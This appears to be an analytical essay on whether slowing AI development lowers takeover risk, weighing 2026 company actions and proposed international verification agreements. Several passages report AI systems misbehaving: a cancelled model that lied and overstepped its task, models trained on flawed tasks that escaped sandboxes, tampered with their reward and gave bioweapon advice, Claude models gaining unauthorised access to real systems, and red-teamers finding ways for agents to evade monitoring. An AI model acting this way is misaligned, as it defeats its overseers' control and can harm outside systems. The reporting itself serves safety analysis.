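The largest falls in takeover risk, from 75 to 45 percent and from 45 to 20 percent, come mostly from people at the company taking the problem seriously and being willing to use whatever lead they have. Having a decade instead of a few months lowers the risk by another 13 points but still leaves it at 7 percent. On these numbers, Amodei's year or two would achieve a lot if companies used it well, but Lifland would still be right that making the risk very small takes much longer.

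The table can't show the effect of time alone, because security, funding and cooperation between governments also improve from row to row. A state that gained ten years but used them as carelessly as before should not expect to reach 7 percent.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious *vulnerabilities* (software flaws that attackers can exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. These included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

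The public waited nine weeks for a version of Mythos. On 9 June, The Next Web reports, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. In late May, the company had said that no AI developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. The delay therefore gave Anthropic time to build better safeguards and its partners time to make repairs.

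Large companies made good use of the added time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations made public in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, so they probably fixed many more than before, though customers still had to install the fixes.

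Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, fared much worse. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of fixes suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic said the number was low because the programme had only just begun and because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it.

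By November, the first part of that explanation no longer held. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) shows that by 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and marked only 217 as fixed. The second part still partly held. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical post from a company that tracks software flaws, traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) puts confirmed fixes at 629, which is still only about one in eight of the flaws reported.

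The main bottleneck is people. Outside reviewers checked 1,368 of the model's findings between 26 August and 2 November, or about 20 a day. Over nearly the same period, the model added more than 200 a day. If the model had stopped adding findings in November, reviewers at that rate would have needed more than four years to check the remaining 31,590.

Anthropic has since started offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a shortage of human reviewers as a limit on the company's earlier work. VulnCheck objects that the new service passes the checking on to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports and rated another six as minor.

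It is hard to say how much safer this made the world. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the number could also be low because the fixes came in time. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what attackers would have done with Mythos if Anthropic had released it in April.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

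OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, only a month after GPT-6 Astra. People expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In late September, the company cancelled the release. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

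The decision almost certainly reduced one risk, because users kept a model that had done better on both tests. But the benefit came from withholding the new model, not from repairing it. According to Davis's (2026) summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI also intended to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for more research.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. The release alone doesn't show that the added time made the model safer. That would require GPT-6.2 to do better than GPT-6.1 on the same two tests because of work that OpenAI would otherwise have skipped.

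Cancelling a release also does little about the risks inside a company. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in July escaped from a test environment, not from a product. OpenAI has tried to deal with this separately through new monitoring tools, which should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026).

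### Anthropic's move of staff to safety work

Anthropic's largest effort began in early April, before any of the summer's incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet fixed criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

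The teams reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and blocked outgoing internet traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic counted more than 18,000 internal security issues fixed by the end of November. The count is a poor measure of risk, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones.

At about the same time, Anthropic spent a month repairing the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. It had been producing these tasks faster than it could check them, and some let models get a high score without doing the work, which is called *reward hacking*. Anthropic froze all changes, found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks, and returned those to training only after fixing them.

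To see what such flaws can lead to, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computers and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

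This experiment is the best evidence from 2026 that time spent on safety can reduce a specific risk. It links a fault that engineers can repair to behaviour that could do serious harm. But all 80 tasks were flawed, compared with somewhat more than a tenth of tasks in the normal mix, so the experiment exaggerates what would have happened if Anthropic had skipped the repairs. The simulations also can't show whether the same repairs would be enough for a much more capable model.

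The work didn't prevent the incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside tester had left an internet connection open by mistake, and Anthropic admits that its spring effort had overlooked such tests. It also suspects that flawed training tasks that got past review contributed to the models' behaviour. In some cases, its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

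Over the next month, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. In November, it reported that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less prone to escape closed environments in controlled tests (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). This is more direct evidence of progress than a list of repairs, though it comes from the company's own announcement.

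Some safety work has even gone faster than planned. In February, Anthropic aimed to become at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It met this goal in October, ahead of its target of January 2027, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The task was well defined and had a clear measure of success, but nobody has a comparable test for the alignment of superintelligent AI, which is what Lifland has doubts about.

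None of this clearly slowed AI progress. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by mid-August Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The company later postponed a training run, which comes closer to a real slowdown. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. But a reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Answering that would require access to the company's plans, which is one reason to want outside evaluators.

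### The missing comparison

All the evidence from 2026 is limited because nobody observed the same model with and without the delay. Companies also chose when to delay and mostly reported the results themselves. The delays lasted weeks or months, which is too short to show whether aligning superintelligent AI would take two years or twenty.

Companies could make better comparisons. Anthropic could choose at random which open-source projects receive its reports first and count how often attackers break into projects in each group. A company could train two small models, one on its normal mix of tasks and one on the repaired mix, and give both the same tests. When a company cancels a release, it could publish the cancelled model's scores beside those of its successor. These experiments would measure what a few months of work can do, and would at least show whether Amodei's estimate of a year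 or two is reasonable for the problems people already know about.

### Whether safety work needs stronger models

If safety researchers in 2023 could learn little because their models were too weak, researchers in 2026 may have the same problem, and a slowdown would delay the stronger models they need.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models help with alignment. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude worked on ten alignment failures, from flattering users to reward hacking, and closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to perfect performance. Its methods also scored higher than those of 28 human safety researchers. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts on deception alone. The model it was correcting there, Gemma-2-2B, was very small.

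Slowing AI progress doesn't necessarily hold back safety research, even if stronger models make that research much faster. The important measure is how much safety work people finish before AI reaches a dangerous level, not before a certain date. Suppose that level is two years away, and researchers do one unit of safety work in the first year and, with better models, five in the second. The table compares three ways of adding one year.

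| Restriction | Safety work done before the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| None | 6 units |
| One-year pause now | 7 units |
| Progress 1.5 times slower throughout | 9 units |
| One-year pause during the second year's progress | 11 units |

A steady slowdown increases the amount of safety work in proportion, because researchers get more time with every generation of models. At half speed, for example, they get twice as long and do twice as much. This is true however strongly the work depends on better models, so that dependence is a much stronger objection to an early pause than to a steady slowdown. A late pause looks best in the table, but a government needs to know how close the dangerous level is to time it, and gets no benefit if it waits too long.

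This calculation assumes that safety researchers keep their chips and can use the newest models. Larsen and Dean's cap would give these researchers more computing power, and annawang's version of the waiting period would let them test a new model while everyone else waited. A rule that simply shut down data centres would slow safety research too.

Anthropic warns in its policy, which PC Gamer quotes, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advances, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company builds it and a 60 percent chance if a rival does, so the careful company makes things worse by stopping. Companies that want to stay in the race have an interest in this argument. It also doesn't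 apply to a slowdown that binds everyone, which Amodei and Lifland both prefer.

### Research that also raises capabilities

Safety research can speed up AI progress. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made models better at following instructions and helped turn them into the chatbots that set off the commercial race. Anthropic's fixes to its training tasks may have a similar effect, because a model that can no longer earn rewards by cheating has to learn to do the tasks.

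Much of the work carries little risk of improving capabilities. Blocking internet traffic or restricting access to model weights, for example, doesn't make a model smarter. For the rest, the obvious remedy is to restrict capabilities research, which limits how quickly a company can use its safety teams' discoveries to build more capable models. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, though, companies may avoid safety research that also improves capabilities, because it would use up their allowance.

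### Attackers also gain time

Repairing software takes time, during which attackers can look for the same flaws. Anthropic used to wait 90 days before publishing the details of a vulnerability. From January 2027, it will wait 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). It is shortening the wait because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to Zorz (*Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). VulnCheck's figures support this. The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding and fixing flaws while the reports waited.

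A slowdown would delay attackers' next tools, but attackers could keep using the ones they have. Whether defenders gain depends on whether they work faster than attackers. A volunteer with hundreds of unread reports has less room before a 30-day deadline than a company that fixes its own code in two weeks. Added time would help defenders most if governments and companies also paid people to check reports and write fixes.

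Repairing a flaw in open-source software benefits both A and B, because the two states use much of the same code. But a company in A's territory holds a private list of thousands of flaws that maintainers have not yet fixed in software B depends on, and B has only the company's word that A's intelligence services will never see the list.

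## What added time has done for verification, institutions and trust

B would also have to rely on A's word that A was slowing down. If B holds back its AI research and A only pretends to, B ends up weaker than if it had not signed the agreement. Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts peace when each state can see what the other is building, so rivals gain most from a delay if they use it to make AI research easier to check.

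### Auditing how a company uses its chips

Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research works only if outsiders know what a company is running on its chips. Their system for checking this has four steps.

1. *Logging.* The company records every job on its chips in a database. Each entry gives the number of chip-hours and, depending on the kind of job, details such as the user, the model, the data and whether the results feed into training.
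2. *Classification.* The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate the jobs that make AI more capable from the rest. The company also estimates how much capacity sits idle, for example as spares or newly delivered racks.
3. *Publication.* The company publishes the share of its computing power that goes to each use. In Larsen and Dean's example, 64 percent goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to customers, 4 percent to screening for misuse and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent sits idle.
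4. *Outside checking.* An independent auditor verifies the published figures.

An auditor who works only from the database will miss any chips the company leaves out of it. Edge cases in the definition of capabilities research leave another gap, though Larsen and Dean think the exact boundary matters little as long as no company can make large capability gains with permitted jobs.

A company could also hide work on chips it reports as idle. Suppose a company under the 15 percent cap secretly does capabilities research on the 7 percent it reports as idle. By the earlier formula for the effect of cutting chips, its progress would be about 2.4 times slower than without the cap, instead of 3.2 times. Electricity meters could expose this, because working chips draw far more power than idle ones.

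Lifland and colleagues propose a way to avoid part of the classification problem. Auditors would check that a company had published all the code and results from its safety allocation, with few exceptions, and wouldn't have to decide what counted as safety research. A company has little reason to develop a commercial advantage in work that its competitors will read.

Even accurate figures wouldn't show how good a company's AI is. A laboratory that finds a much better training method can advance quickly on 15 percent of its chips, and its next disclosure will look the same as the last. Lifland and colleagues would therefore also let outside evaluators test unreleased models.

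### What a rival government would have to check

Beijing is unlikely to rely on an auditor hired by an American company. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a rival would need inspectors to confirm that the computing a state declares produced the models and outputs it reports, and that those models meet the agreed rules. Inspectors would also have to rule out undeclared computing, whether in known data centres, hidden ones or scattered collections of chips.

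Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Security features inside AI chips could log the chips' activity. Taps on the connections between chips could record the data that passes through, and sensors could measure power use, so that inspectors could compare both with the declared work. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These human sources could start soonest because they need little new technology, but they may fail if a violation involves only a few people who are loyal and good at lying. The technical methods could eventually give stronger evidence, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solve many open problems.

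Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every job. If they check a random 1 percent and can recognise disguised jobs, a state that disguises 300 has only a 5 percent chance of escaping notice. Hidden data centres are harder to catch, because the random checks cover only known sites.

Estimates of how long verification would take to build depend on what inspectors have to verify. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can already check, or will soon be able to check, how much computing power exists and how its owners divide it between training and running models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states couldn't today verify more detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume pessimistic conditions, in which developers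 can spread training across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spies use AI for secret work. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify after those five years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is more optimistic and predicts that suitable monitoring technology for data centres will take one to two years. Its author contributed to the plan and has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology.

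The year that Larsen and Dean's cap would gain might just be enough under the shorter estimate, but it is far less than the five years in the longer one. The longer estimate is also measured in years of serious effort, so a delay doesn't bring verification closer if nobody funds the work.

### Two agreements that depend on added time

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

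The other proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want to prevent superintelligence until the world can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use.

| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
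|---|---|---|
| Limit | A capability ceiling that both states raise together, with a pause at the level of the best human minds | No training above 10²⁴ operations, official approval above 10²², and a ban on research towards superintelligence |
| Verification | Both states track the chips and inspect each other's data centres | Inspectors monitor all large groups of chips, and states interview researchers and protect whistleblowers |
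| Condition for going further | Great confidence that the AI systems are aligned | A years-long record of success in alignment, agreement on methods, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project |
| Expected length | Until about 2040 | Potentially decades |

Under the draft treaty, nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. A small hidden group could still break the rules, but only slowly. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

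The treaty restricts research because better methods would otherwise make the limits on chips ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval, just below the lower threshold, could match the capability of today's 10²⁴-operation runs. They think states can police the research ban because at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. But a few of those people working in secret would be much harder to find than a data centre.

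Plan A lets AI progress continue. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, which they then move to sites where both can send inspectors. Companies keep training and selling AI below the ceiling, and people everywhere can use the results. In the mid-2030s, the two states pause and use AI systems about as capable as the best human minds to work on alignment.

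Plan A relies less on a slow power shift than on both states becoming stronger together. Sharing algorithms and raising the ceiling at the same time would keep the leading state's advantage small, but a gap could still open. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows 150 percent a year and a Chinese one that grows 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown nine times as much. The plan therefore also limits AI-driven industrial growth to special zones that both states can monitor.

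Around 2040, the governments in the scenario give aligned AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. This would solve much of the commitment problem, because the AI systems could enforce agreements, like the sheriff that Fearon's two gunslingers lacked. But each state would have to be sure that the systems weren't secretly working for the other, which takes far more confidence than an agreement about chips.

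### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the strongest technical case that Plan A's added time could leave the two rival states worse off. Under the plan, they hold back software but keep building chips, because large models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small, opaque ones. The world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

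The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes runaway progress about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same progress could take less than a day. B would have no time to renegotiate, and each state would be tempted to cheat first for fear that the other would. If a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented runaway progress, the pause could even cause what it was meant to avoid.

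More chips also make inspection harder. If inspectors lose track of 1.5 percent of a stock that has grown a hundredfold, the missing chips amount to 1.5 times the original stock. To keep the missing amount at 1.5 percent of the original stock, they would have to find 99.985 percent of the chips.

The Plan A scenario places each state's data centres where the other can destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, a state that couldn't defend its chips there would destroy them as it left to keep its rival from seizing them. Both states would then fall back on smaller reserves that reflected the balance before the deal.

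Forethought doubts that this threat would work. A cheating state might copy its new models to a safe place before its rival noticed, or send troops to protect the data centres. Its main doubt is whether the rival would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, a state holds back because it fears retaliation, but here, if the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing it would probably lose its own. It would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could replace them, which by then could make up most of the physical economy on both sides.

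China would also end up relatively weaker. In the scenario's figures for 2040, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but its protected reserve is only a tenth of the American one. China's threat has the same problem as the promises it is supposed to enforce, because when the time came to act, China would have good reasons not to, and the United States would know this.

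Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wipe out much of two economies. It also suggests freezing the stock of chips and letting software advance slowly. States could add chips later if they needed them, but few governments would agree to scrap chips they already had. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer.

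### Promising not to use an advantage

A might instead keep its lead and promise never to threaten B's survival, a strategy that *Demonstrating Restraint* examines for the United States. The paper gives two reasons B might doubt this promise. The advantage could be worth so much that any penalty A accepts today would look trivial later, and A's leaders or their aims could change once A was able to dominate.

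| Measure | How it might reassure B | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage A's reputation | With a decisive advantage, A may no longer need anyone's goodwill |
| Paying a large cost now | It might show that A is sincere | An aggressive A would pay too, to avoid an early attack |
| AI that refuses to help attack other states | A would lose the means | Developers can't make refusals reliable, and B can't rule out secret models |
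| More say for Congress over first strikes | More people would have to agree | A very short or covert attack might escape the rules |
| Assets in the hands of a third party | A would lose them if it attacked | A could take them back by force or outgrow their value |

The second row is the least intuitive. Sacrifices normally reveal a state's intentions because only a sincere state will make them. But an aggressive A gains even more than a peaceful one from preventing an early attack, since it gets the chance to dominate everyone afterwards. It will therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful A would make.

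Escrow, in which a third party holds A's assets, avoids this difficulty because A gets them back only if it behaves. But their value could shrink relative to A's growing wealth. If A deposits a tenth of its yearly output and its economy then doubles every year, the deposit is worth about 0.3 percent of yearly output after five years. The paper suggests that A instead keep chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if A attacked. Plan A's foreign data centres follow a similar logic.

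Some reassurances could also frighten B. The United States could let more members of Congress see its most secret weapons programmes, or promise to use AI-designed weapons only against aggressors. But B might conclude from either step that such weapons were coming. The paper also discusses weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and mechanisms that would destroy important American assets if the United States struck first. According to the paper, both ideas are speculative, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits today.

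Added time helps only partly with these problems. Regular talks let B notice if A's aims are changing, and engineers could learn to build AI that refuses reliably. But a state's good behaviour over twenty years in which others can punish it is weak evidence of how it would act once they no longer can. Escrow might help more if A couldn't recover its assets until some years after gaining the advantage, because B could use those years to catch up or negotiate a new order.

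### What governments and companies did in 2026

Outside evaluators made the most concrete progress. Besides its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR helped test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), one of its researchers and another from Redwood Research worked with deep access for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. By October, the company was monitoring all such runs for its most capable models.

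A few weeks of access exposed a gap that OpenAI could close within months. But a rival state would want access that a company couldn't withdraw. The companies chose to give these evaluators access, and Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could see.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*). Its four points centre on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord leaves the United States with self-regulation. In December, the companies gave themselves until the 31st to hire outside auditors and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These audits could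 grow into the kind of checking that Larsen and Dean propose, but the accord sets no limit on AI progress for auditors to check.

The US government's AI evaluators may have become less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the federal AI standards centre, an independent part of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. This probably matters little to Beijing, which would want its own inspectors anyway. It matters more in the United States, where Congress and the public would have to believe the centre if it found that a company had kept to a limit.

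Congress hasn't yet passed a law that would make such limits binding. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it passed in January 2027, they wouldn't begin until July 2028, several months after the date by which Jurkovic thinks superintelligence could arrive.

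The United States and China have at least started talking. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that they would hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help B find out whether a cyberattack was deliberate or caused by an out-of-control AI system, which would be valuable in a crisis even if neither side slows down.

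Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account stressed human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The two governments are therefore far from a text that inspectors could apply.

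### How waiting can make agreement harder

Scher and colleagues want a treaty soon because they expect verification to become harder. Chips spread to more places, and governments that come to see AI as a source of military power may build secret data centres. A dangerous model is also harder to control once trained, because inspectors must watch everyone who might run a copy, not just the training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else did.

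These are arguments for starting limits early. Chips spread while countries wait for an agreement, but once an agreement is in place and the chips are tracked, inspectors have a chance to improve. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could impose a simple pause with almost no preparation and replace it later with better rules. They would start with a domestic pause and then invite other countries to join.

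An agreement that starts early also has to last longer. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, a slowdown has a 56 percent chance of failing within the 12 years that Krainin's condition required at a discount rate of 4 percent. Failure is almost certain over the 49 years required at 1 percent. The slow power shift that bargaining theory recommends may therefore take longer than any agreement can be expected to last.

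The same author estimates a roughly 20 percent chance that a secret project overtakes Plan A or comes close enough to force the other states to act. A slowdown that starts too early or works badly could also use up political support and let rivals catch up while doing little for safety. The author still strongly favours a well-run slowdown, estimating the chance of a great future at 95 percent if Plan A goes as described, 50 percent with a ten-year slowdown that relies only on strict limits on chips, and 20 percent with no slowdown.

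The 95 percent figure leaves out the possibility of breakdown. If half of all attempts failed and every failure ended in disaster, the chance of a great future would fall to about 48 percent, still more than twice the figure for no slowdown. On the author's numbers, then, the risk of breakdown weakens the case for trying without overturning it. But the numbers are personal judgements, and a reader who put the chance of a great future without a slowdown at 50 percent would reach the opposite conclusion.

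Distrust may be harder to overcome than the technical problems. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that make Plan A attractive to China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection lets each side check whether the other is complying, but they would still have to agree on how large a lead the deal should allow.
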